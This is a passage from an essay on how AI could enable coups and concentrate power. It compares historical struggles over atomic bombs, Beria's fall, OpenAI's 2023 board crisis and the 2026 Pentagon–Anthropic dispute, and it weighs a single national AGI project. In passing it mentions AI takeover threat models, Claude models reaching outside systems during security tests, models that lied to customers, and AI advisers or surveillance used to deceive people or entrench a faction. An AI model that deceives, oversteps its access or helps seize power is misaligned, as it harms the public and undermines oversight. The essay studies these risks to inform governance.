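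A faction might also use AI to influence what people expect. In one of Forethought's hypothetical cases, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser. A group of officers takes control of it and uses it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. Few soldiers resist, because each believes the others have already accepted the coup. The officers still need the soldiers' cooperation, but they get it through a system the soldiers trust. Several independent advisers would make this harder, just as Erdoğan's phone call weakened the effect of the rebels' broadcast.

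*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how companies use AI internally, argues that seizing power has usually required human intermediaries and left paper trails. AI could reduce both, so the people able to stop a plot might learn of it only when it was nearly complete.

These arguments are strong on speed but weaker on what would happen in the first few hours. A faction with a brief advantage still needs forces that will act, and in late 2026 nearly all of them have human crews, pilots or commanders. The advantage also has to look permanent. The Soviet plotters failed once they lost confidence in their own soldiers. At present, AI is more likely to help a faction persuade, mislead or watch people than to let it manage without them.

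A head of government attempting a coup would need fewer people to change sides than a general would. Most soldiers and officials already obey the government, so an executive coup may only require them to keep doing so. If machines took over the jobs in which someone might refuse an order, the head of government could remove an important check without recruiting any new supporters.

Designers of military AI therefore face a trade-off, because automated units that refuse every order to act inside the country can neither join a coup nor stop one. Forethought suggests such a ban as one option, which would leave the human army solely responsible for dealing with domestic revolts. In the officer example, the commander would then have to win over 30 of the 75 human-led units instead of 5. This protection would disappear if the human army became too small to affect the outcome.

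### Measuring the dependence on people

Governments and researchers could track whether a faction's need for people is shrinking by counting the people who can refuse to cooperate and measuring how long the machines can operate without them. These would be better measures than the number of robots, because a faction needs more people's consent to use 1,000 robots with 1,000 pilots than to use 100 robots that obey one officer.

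| What to measure | A sign that a faction needs fewer people |
|---|---|
| Armed robots per human operator | One person can direct dozens, or nobody has to approve an attack |
| Time between repairs, reloading and battery changes | Robots hold positions for weeks instead of about two days |
| Largest share of combat units that one person can command without anyone else's consent | The share approaches what a coup would need |
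| People who must take part in training and approving a frontier model | A few leaders could complete the work without an independent reviewer noticing |
| Time that a data center and its power supply run without their usual staff | They run for months, including through serious faults |

Some of these figures would require tests. An army could give automated units an unlawful order in an exercise and record how many people had a chance to stop it. An AI developer could ask a small team to train a modest model using only AI assistance, while auditors checked which tasks still needed outside help. Repeating both tests each year would reveal a trend that can't be seen by counting drones or lines of code.

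Competition will make it hard to keep people involved. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and perhaps cheaper. It suggests that each country might benefit from insisting that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. That would also leave people in each country who could refuse to join a coup.

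The share of an army that one person can command is the most urgent of these figures, because a small increase could change many officers' decisions at once. Forethought wants a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A legislature could most easily pass such a limit while few weapons are autonomous and no commander would have to give any up.

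## How past struggles moved control of a powerful technology

A legal limit on one commander's machines works only if people still obey it when someone powerful wants to break it. Boards, shared keys and auditors at a central facility would have the same weakness, since they all rely on formal authority. A faction might win by other means, such as staff loyalty, control of money or machines, or armed force, and a court might not stop it in time. Each of these mattered in at least one of four struggles between 1946 and 2026, two over nuclear weapons and two over AI.

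### Custody of America's atomic bombs

The US Army ran the project that built the first atomic bombs, but Congress put civilians in control of them. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Harry Truman signed in August 1946, created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. At the start of 1947 the commission took over the laboratories, factories and weapons. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wanted the armed forces to keep the finished bombs. The commissioners refused, and the secretary of war conceded.

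However, the Act let the president direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces without asking Congress again, so the military needed to persuade only the president to get them back.

In July 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the US military tried to take custody of atomic bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Defence Secretary James Forrestal argued that divided responsibility could cause delay after a surprise attack, and that the crews who would drop the bombs needed to know them well. David Lilienthal, who chaired the commission, replied that the bomb was unlike any other weapon and that civilians should keep it. Truman had told Forrestal days earlier that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one, and he sided with Lilienthal.

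Formal authority decided that dispute, but the commission had less control over the bombs than it appeared to. Soldiers guarded the storage sites, and the commission had too few people to assemble the weapons without the military crews who had learned to do it. It did control the cores, the nuclear material a bomb needed to produce a nuclear explosion.

The Korean War led President Harry Truman to loosen the Atomic Energy Commission's control of American nuclear weapons. In the summer of 1950 he let the air force move bombs without their nuclear cores to Britain and Guam. In April 1951 he ordered the commission to hand over nine cores, and in September 1952 he approved military custody of the weapons kept overseas and some of those at home. President Dwight Eisenhower transferred most of the stockpile to the military during the 1950s, and President Lyndon Johnson transferred nearly all the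 remaining finished weapons in 1967.

Changes in bomb design also shifted control toward the military. In the late 1950s the laboratories began to produce nuclear bombs with the core sealed inside, so the Atomic Energy Commission could no longer hold the core while the air force held the rest. Coded locks restored some of this separation in the 1960s, because a unit could have a complete bomb but not the code to arm it.

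Each transfer in these 20 years was a president's lawful decision, not a seizure. Presidents kept the authority to order the weapons' use, except where they delegated it, and the commission continued to design and build the bombs. But the case shows the risk of laws that put a civilian in charge and let the head of government change this by a simple order. If soldiers already guard the imagined facility and military engineers can run its machines, a war would give the head of government a good reason to hand the military the remaining control. Requiring the legislature's consent for a transfer would at least force an open debate.

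### Why the bomb project did not protect Beria

Lavrentiy Beria had far more personal power over the Soviet bomb than Lilienthal had over the American one. Stalin put him in charge of the project in August 1945, as head of a Special Committee that could take people and materials from the rest of the economy. Beria had led the secret police from 1938 until the end of the war, and prisoners from its labour camps built many of the project's sites. The physicist Igor Kurchatov led the scientific work, and the first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949.

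When Stalin died in March 1953, Beria kept control of the project and became first deputy premier. He also took over an enlarged interior ministry, which controlled the police, the security service and its own troops. In the imagined facility, he would be project director, security chief and minister at once.

Beria's colleagues feared that he would use the police against them. Nikita Khrushchev, a senior party secretary, sounded out the other leaders and won over the premier, Georgy Malenkov, who had been Beria's ally. Beria's ministry supplied the Kremlin guards, so the plotters needed other armed men, and the defence minister brought in army officers by car. On June 26, during a leadership meeting, Marshal Georgy Zhukov and several other officers entered the room and arrested Beria. Tanks moved into Moscow in case Beria's troops tried to free him, but the troops made no attempt. The participants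 had reason to exaggerate their own parts, and their memoirs disagree about who did what, but the army's role is not in doubt.

The leadership abolished the Special Committee on the same day and moved the project to a new ministry, named the Ministry of Medium Machine Building to hide its purpose. The minister, Vyacheslav Malyshev, had run tank production during the war. Kurchatov and most of the senior managers stayed on, and on August 12 they tested the first Soviet thermonuclear weapon. A special court condemned Beria in December, and an army general shot him.

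The atomic bomb project had earned Beria prestige and Stalin's gratitude, but Stalin was now dead, and the project gave Beria no way to defend himself in a meeting room. He could not use an atomic bomb against a few men with pistols. The scientists and factory managers had no reason to fight for him, because they depended on the state for everything they used, and another official could supply it just as well. His police were a much better defence, but his rivals overcame them by bringing in people from outside the police.

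Running the nuclear project may even have weakened Beria's position. At a party meeting in July, one of the project's managers said that Beria had approved the thermonuclear test without consulting Malenkov. The speakers were justifying an arrest they had already made, so the charge is weak evidence of why they made it. Still, other leaders could take it seriously because it suggested that Beria treated a state weapon as his own.

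Khrushchev had to approach his colleagues in person to plot against Beria, and any of them could have given him away. An AI model monitoring officials' messages and meetings might have alerted Beria in time, provided that the plotters used channels it could monitor. The director of an AI project who had such a model would have an advantage that control of the bomb did not give Beria.

### A forecast for China's leadership

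Harris and Harris of Gladstone AI forecast a similar struggle in China over superintelligence, which does not yet exist. In their forecast, senior officials fight for control before the technology can give Xi Jinping complete power.

McMahon and Slantchev's model of when a general rebels helps explain the timing, if a senior official reasons the same way. The official rebels if q × (s − b) exceeds c. As before, s is the coup's chance of success, b is the share of benefits under the present ruler, q is the chance of then surviving outside threats, and c is the cost of trying. All figures here are invented, with q fixed at 0.75 and c at 0.2.

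| Stage | s | b | q × (s − b) | The official's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone expects superintelligence | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.075 | Stay loyal |
| The official expects to lose influence soon | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Rebel |
| AI surveillance makes plots easy to detect | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.075 | Stay loyal |

The danger is greatest after officials lose confidence in their future and before the leader's AI can catch them. A leader who expects this has a reason to shorten that period by introducing surveillance early, but doing so could alarm the officials sooner.

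Beria's fall partly fits Harris and Harris's forecast, since his colleagues struck before he could consolidate his power. But they feared his control of the police, and Stalin's death had left no settled leader. Xi is a settled leader, and he has removed several of China's most senior generals since 2023. The removals give the remaining officers more to fear but also make it riskier for them to confide in one another. The forecast is plausible, but the Soviet case is little help in estimating how likely it is.

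### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board had clear legal authority over the company's chief executive but lost a power struggle with him in five days. A non-profit controlled the business, and its directors owed their duty to its mission of developing AGI safely for everyone's benefit. Investors had no vote, and Microsoft had no seat on the board despite having committed about $13 billion.

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said they kept the plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine it if he found out. Microsoft learned of the decision just before the public did.

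Secrecy worked for Khrushchev because soldiers arrested Beria before his supporters could react. OpenAI's directors had no similar force to carry out their decision. It could take effect only if the staff kept working under a new chief executive, and the directors had not prepared them for the change.

Over the weekend, investors and employees pressed the board to reinstate Altman. The directors refused and appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video service Twitch, to run the company. They also discussed a merger with Anthropic, but it did not happen. On Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory inside Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, signed it even though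 he had voted to dismiss Altman.

Microsoft's compute made this threat believable. Researchers who leave an AI company normally lose access to its computers, but Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computers and could supply similar ones to a new laboratory. Nadella said Microsoft had the rights it needed to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. The board could have kept its legal authority, offices and copy of the weights but been left with almost no staff to use them.

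Late on November 21, the company announced that Altman would return under a new board. Only one of the directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, remained on it. The new board hired a law firm to investigate. In March 2024, the firm concluded that the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

The employees had several reasons to sign the letter. Many trusted Altman, and the board had given them little reason to change their minds. They were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have cost them a lot of money. The letter therefore shows how much power the staff had, but it is weaker evidence about whether the board was right.

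OpenAI's legal structure has since changed more than who holds final authority over it. The company planned to end the non-profit's control of the business, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft received about 27%. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a model's release.

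Formally, a board could still dismiss the chief executive. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, so few of them could judge the company from outside. Microsoft lost its right of first refusal over new computing contracts, and OpenAI now rents machines from several suppliers. This makes OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, but also means that several companies could hire departing staff.

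Automation could matter more than any of these rules. The employees won because OpenAI could not do without them. In Forethought's fictional Project Prometheus, the director replaces the researchers with AI before anyone challenges him. A chief executive who had done the same could not rely on staff threatening to leave, and would not need to if the AI obeyed only the executive. A board in dispute with that executive would need its own control over access rights, or a cloud provider willing to follow the board's orders.

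### The Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026

The most recent of the four struggles began over the wording of a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon widely used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis. "Department of War" is the defence department's current name for itself.

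The fullest public account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms had always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon still gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

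Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

The Pentagon objected mainly to the principle. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei in February that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had not raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

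Both sides had a serious case. An army that has to call a supplier during an operation has given up some control over that operation, and voters did not elect Amodei. But "lawful" is a weak limit where the law lags behind the technology, and the government that wanted the freedom to use Claude would also have been the first to judge what was lawful.

### The threat to compel Anthropic

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile because together they implied that Claude was both dangerous and essential.

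Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the Act's main section contains two powers. One lets the government go to the front of the queue for a product that a company already sells. The government uses it regularly, and it was not in dispute. Under the other, the president can make companies accept contracts and can decide how they distribute goods and services. Presidents have hardly used the power over distribution since the Korean War.

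Whether the second power would have worked depended on what the Pentagon demanded:

- **Claude without the contract terms.** The government could say that this was the same model on different conditions. Anthropic could say that it sold unrestricted Claude to nobody, and that the rules normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thought the Act's broad wording arguably favoured the government.
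- **A retrained Claude.** Forcing Anthropic to train the restrictions out of the model would look much more like ordering a new product. It might also violate free speech, if courts treat training as a form of expression. When the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, one judge refused, although the FBI was relying on a weaker law.

The first demand concerns access rights and the second concerns the model's obedience, so the law gave a private developer more protection over obedience, which would matter most in a seizure of power. A central facility would not have this protection, because the state would already own the model and employ the people who train it. An official who wanted the model's restrictions removed could tell its trainers to remove them.

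Rozenshtein also pointed out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. But Amodei published his refusal on February 26, and the government excluded the company instead of compelling it.

### Two designations and two courts

On the afternoon of February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Several agencies cut off access within hours, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences. Yet on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to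 agreeing a contract.

The Pentagon had used two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under the first law. On April 8, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit left the designation under the second law in force. Its ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), did not decide whether that designation was legal. The court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, and ruled for the government. In the San Francisco case, Anthropic said that the legal principles affected every federal contractor whose views the government disliked, according to Metz (2026), in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

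The two rulings reflected different attitudes to national security, but both could be in force at once. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own contracts, while other agencies and customers were free to use it.

Lin went further in the final judgment on August 27, ruling that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism of the government, and had given it no fair chance to respond first. The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model once delivered, the Pentagon argued instead that the real danger was a sabotaged update. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* called the ruling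 a major legal victory.

Anthropic's victory was partial. Lin rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and the judgment left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from someone else. A week later, on September 3, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under the second law was still in force, so his statement did not defy the court, although it sounded as if it did.

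On September 25 the Washington court upheld that designation by two votes to one, ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The difference between the laws explains part of the result. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers manipulation by "any person" and, in the majority's view, does not require hostile intent. The majority accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could restrict military operations even if the company could not alter the model afterwards.

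The courts also reached different conclusions about motive from the same facts. Lin found that the punishment resulted from Anthropic's public criticism, while the Washington majority found that it resulted from the company's refusal of a contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, wrote that a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law meant.

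On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

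### What each side kept

Each side kept the control it already had. Anthropic still decides how to train Claude and on what terms to sell it, and the Pentagon still decides whose models it uses. Both could refuse because they had alternatives. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work, and Anthropic had many other customers. Even within the government, several agencies were discussing or using Anthropic's Mythos by the time of Lin's judgment.

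The law protected Anthropic, but slowly. The government excluded the company within a few days, while a first court order took another month and the final judgment in San Francisco took six months. A company with billions of dollars in revenue could wait that long. The director of a state facility who refused an order to remove a model's restrictions would probably lose the job long before a court heard the case, and a successor could carry out the order in the meantime.

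The Washington ruling could also affect a struggle inside a government. If restrictions that a developer trains into a model can count as a risk to the military, a defence minister could call a safeguard against coups a risk too. Forethought wants military AI to refuse unlawful orders. A minister who wanted it to obey every order might argue that any refusal endangered operations, and judges reluctant to interfere in a war might accept that argument.

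### What the four struggles share

In each of these cases, the outcome depended on whether the people and suppliers behind the technology would work with one side or the other. No one won by using the technology itself. The bomb did not help the air force get custody, and it did not save Beria. Neither Altman nor the Pentagon needed an AI model to get their way.

| Struggle | Formal authority | Staff and resources | Force | Courts and statutes |
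|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of atomic bombs | Decided each transfer, through the president | Helped the military, which had crews, aircraft and bases | None | Put civilians in charge but let the president change this |
| Beria's fall | Beria's posts did not protect him | Scientists worked on under a new minister | Decided the outcome | A court judged Beria six months after the arrest |
| OpenAI | The board had it and lost | Decided the outcome, through the employees and Microsoft | None | No court ruled during the five days |
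| Pentagon and Anthropic | Let the government stop buying | Gave both sides alternatives | None | Limited the government's punishment of the company |

People with formal authority got their way when those who had to carry out their orders were willing to do so. The Atomic Energy Commission handed over its nuclear cores when Truman told it to, but OpenAI's employees would not work for the leader the board chose. Soldiers decided one of the two struggles that ended within days, and employees decided the other. Law had the most influence in the two that lasted for months or years. A faction at a central facility would therefore do best to finish quickly, before a legislature or a court could act.

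These patterns are suggestive, but four cases cannot establish a general rule. If a pattern holds in only half of all such struggles, four cases picked at random would still all fit it about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If a writer looks for ten independent patterns of this kind, the chance that at least one fits all four cases is about 48% (1 − (1 − 0.5⁴)¹⁰).

The four cases are also a biased sample, since all of them became famous because control changed hands or an open fight broke out. Many other disputes must have ended quietly in a budget meeting or a private conversation, and those may be the best guide to bureaucratic capture. Two of the four cases took place largely inside a government, one inside a company, and one between a government and a company, but none took place at a state facility that held frontier AI.

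A better test would start from a list of disputes over many strategic technologies, including little-known disputes. Researchers would record who held each layer of control at the start of each dispute before looking up who won. The nuclear programmes of Britain, France, India and Pakistan would be good places to begin, along with early rocketry and code-breaking.

Even a much larger sample of past cases would have the same limitation. In every earlier case, people fought over a technology that could not take part in the fight. A frontier model could advise its holder, watch the holder's rivals and do some of the work of staff who refused to cooperate. The finding that advanced AI is most likely to overturn is therefore that control of the technology matters less than the cooperation of the people around it.

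## Whether one facility makes a country and its AI project safer

A country might accept a higher risk of a coup if a central facility made frontier AI much safer in other ways. One guarded project might keep model weights from foreign spies and end the race between companies to release models first. It would also put the country's best AI in one place, under a few leaders who would have to learn about problems in time to fix them.

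### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the two arrangements. Its writers, Davidson and Hadshar, call it a rough research note. They use "centralising" to mean merging the Western projects, or closing all but the leader, so that only one carries out pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Western" mostly means American. A law limiting what several companies could train would not count as centralising.

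They expect a single project to reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside it could still race each other, and regulation could slow separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, because companies may check each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, or attract customers with a safer product.

The evidence from 2026 on this "race to the top" is mixed. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June. In a reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei said he believes the company lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. But he also said that competitors advertise looser biological safeguards to win customers from Anthropic. Calvin pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or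 stop, whatever its rivals did, if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. A single project would face less pressure to loosen its safeguards but would also have less reason to advertise good ones.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American compute could lengthen the American lead, which would give the project time to pause when its models became dangerous. However, the project might be slow and bureaucratic, and China might respond by pooling its own resources. If the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, pausing would also be politically difficult, however long the lead.

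Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that centralising would concentrate power. In addition to the reasons in Forethought's later report on coups, they argue that a government has limited attention and only one president, so a single project would become much more entangled with the White House than each of five would. The project's leaders could promise to share their models and accept checks, but without competitors they could easily break these promises.

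Their tentative best guess is that centralising would be bad overall because of this concentration of power, and they warn against being very confident that it would be good. They also think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

One version they like would limit a central project to pre-training and safety tests. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. The imagined facility could work this way, but its staff would still have the best model to themselves, and the restriction would last only as long as someone could enforce it.

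### Theft and sabotage

A single project's weights should be harder to steal, because it would have fewer security systems to defend, more money and closer help from the intelligence services. Davidson and Hadshar reply that it would also attract stronger and earlier attacks, and might even have more weak points. In their example, a spy could try to recruit any of 300 people across three companies with 100 employees each, but a government that spent heavily on one project might hire 1,000.

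Critics who commented on the note objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. One gave an example in which a thief has a 50% chance of success against a central project. If there are three projects instead, and the thief's chance against each is only 33% because attackers must divide their effort, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. By the same arithmetic, the thief's chance against each project would have to fall to about 21% for the three together to be as safe as the single project.

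The example assumes that all three have equally good models. Weights from a developer a year behind would be worth less to a thief. Davidson and Hadshar also reply that the projects only need to be secure enough, not as secure as a central facility. They expected that the US government could provide Security Level 4, and perhaps Level 5, for two to five projects.

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, which introduced these levels, gives each side some support. It lists 38 ways to attack a developer, including bribery and tampering with hardware, and matches each level to a class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. It advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and to let fewer people reach them. Several companies could each do this separately, without sharing a facility. But RAND expected that defending weights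 against the most capable attackers would take much more investment over the following years, and a government could more easily pay for that at one facility than at five.

Spreading a project across several sites makes theft easier but makes it less likely that sabotage will destroy the whole project. A thief has to succeed at only one site, whereas a saboteur who wants to deprive a country of frontier AI has to disable all of them. If an attack on a site works 20% of the time and the attacks are independent, a country with one site loses everything 20% of the time, while a country with three loses everything 0.8% of the time (0.2³). The country with three sites does lose at least one of them 49% of the time.

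Backups of the weights would limit the damage, but each backup is another target for thieves, and chips can't be backed up. Gladstone's specialists thought that one cheap attack could shut down a large data center for at least six months. A country with a single site would have nowhere else to run its best models in the meantime.

Using several sites gives less protection if they share a supplier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests, all built by the same outside partner. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. If several companies had used that partner's tests, all of them could have had the same fault.

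A country can rebuild a sabotaged site but cannot take back a stolen copy of its AI, which is a reason to choose the best possible protection from theft. But if the government expects a war within the year, losing its AI to sabotage for six months could be worse than having a copy stolen.

### How a rival might respond

Another critic thought Davidson and Hadshar's comparison was unfair. A central project might have better models at any given date, and better models are more tempting to steal. If we compare projects at the same level of capability, the temptation is equal and the central project has better security.

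The authors disagreed that the temptation would be equal. They thought China would see centralisation as proof that the US considered AGI the most important technology and meant to dominate it, and would then try harder both to steal the weights and to build its own AGI. The critic found this plausible, but said a government might centralise to make AI safe rather than to win a race. The authors thought beating China was the more likely motive.

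Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a broader case against a state race in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They start from the assumptions that usually support such a race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. If so, a state that is about to lose has a strong reason to sabotage the leading state or go to war. Haste also makes the winner more likely to lose control of its AI. Even if the winner keeps control, whoever runs the system could use it against their own country's institutions and, if the country is a democracy, end democratic rule.

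Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. Suppose that a country gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the two choices are worth:

- holding back: 3p
- racing: 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1

Holding back is better for a country if the probability that its rival will also hold back is greater than 0.5. A guarded facility that looks like the start of a race would make the rival think the country is less likely to hold back, and could set off the race its builders feared.

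The conclusion depends on how much a country would gain by racing alone. If it would get 4 instead of 2, racing is worth 3p + 1, which is always more than 3p. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which trust alone can't solve. Supporters of a national project tend to see the contest this way because they expect the winner to gain lasting superiority. Katzke and Futerman reply that the dangers of winning make it worth much less.

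A central facility could also make an agreement easier to keep. Foreign inspectors could watch one huge site more easily than dozens of commercial data centers, and a commenter on Forethought's note observed that a single project is easier to stop than many. That advantage would depend on the government letting inspectors in, which conflicts with most of the security arguments for building the facility.

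### Whether one safe project is enough

The most serious objection to Davidson and Hadshar concerns AI takeover. A commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn, where some balls are misaligned systems, meaning AI with aims its developers did not intend. More projects mean more draws. If each draw has a 5% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in five independent draws is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). The commenter also thought one misaligned system could do more harm than several aligned ones could prevent, because destroying is easier than protecting.

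One author answered that more projects also mean more attempts to solve the problem, and that a single responsible developer could change the outcome for everyone. It might share a method for aligning AI, or produce convincing experimental evidence that ordinary training leads to AI that seeks power. It could also use its own aligned AI to check other developers' models.

Both arguments use the same probabilities and differ only in what counts as success. Suppose each project has an independent 40% chance of making its AI safe.

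| Number of projects | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 16% |
| 5 | 92% | 1% |

Five projects are much better than one if a single safe system can protect everyone, but far worse if a single unsafe system can ruin everyone. The author expected the first case to hold for AI at the time and for the next few years, but thought this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

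The two sides moved closer over time. The critic became more hopeful about experimental evidence but less hopeful about customers, who had kept using capable models that lied to them. The author agreed, said that other conversations had increased the worry about racing, and concluded that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at below 10%, which is lower than many of their critics' estimates. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher may reasonably accept more concentrated power in return for fewer chances of such a catastrophe. But they would also need to believe that a central project would be careful, which depends largely on whether its leaders find out what is going wrong.

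### Why leaders may not hear bad news

Soviet nuclear power is a well-documented case of secrecy making a dangerous technology more dangerous. The Leningrad nuclear plant belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the secretive body that took over Beria's bomb project. In 1975 one of the plant's reactors had an accident that pointed to flaws in the design. The Chernobyl plant had reactors of the same type but belonged to another ministry, and its operators did not know what had gone wrong at Leningrad.

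Tests at a third plant in 1983 showed that lowering the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly increase its power. The designers knew this, but Chernobyl still had the old rods in April 1986, when its operators pressed the emergency shutdown button and the reactor exploded. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the UN's atomic energy agency, later listed poor exchange of information between the organisations involved among the causes.

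An AI facility could repeat this pattern inside one compound. Engineers with clearance for only one part of the system might find a fault without knowing that colleagues next door had seen it too. The project director might then hide it from a minister who is deciding whether to give half the machines to a rival team. If staff expect this, they may stop looking for faults that will only get them into trouble.

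Staff at a single facility would fear losing their jobs more than employees of a private company would. OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave in 2023 because Microsoft had offered them work. If a country has only one frontier project, an engineer who loses their clearance there can no longer do such work in that country. Fear of losing their jobs would also discourage people from using dissent channels.

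Private companies have a milder form of the same problem. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and wrote that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers the same week. He gives no reason for the dismissals, so they are not evidence of retaliation. Robinson was free to publish an essay and give a long interview about his reasons, whereas a former engineer from a classified site could face prosecution for revealing as much detail.

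Rivalry can also expose faults, because a team that wants its competitor's budget has a strong reason to report the competitor's mistakes. This improves safety only if someone neutral checks the reports, because otherwise leaders may learn to dismiss every warning as an attack.

### What outside assessors found in 2026

Outsiders can tell leaders, and sometimes the public, things that employees won't. The best evidence comes from a pilot exercise by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the danger from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same four weeks. If there were only one national project, outsiders would have no second developer to compare it with.

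In an August risk report on its own models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment causes a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, that filters meant to stop a model from helping to make biological weapons did not run on the contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Even a company that works hard on safety can leave such a gap open for eleven months.

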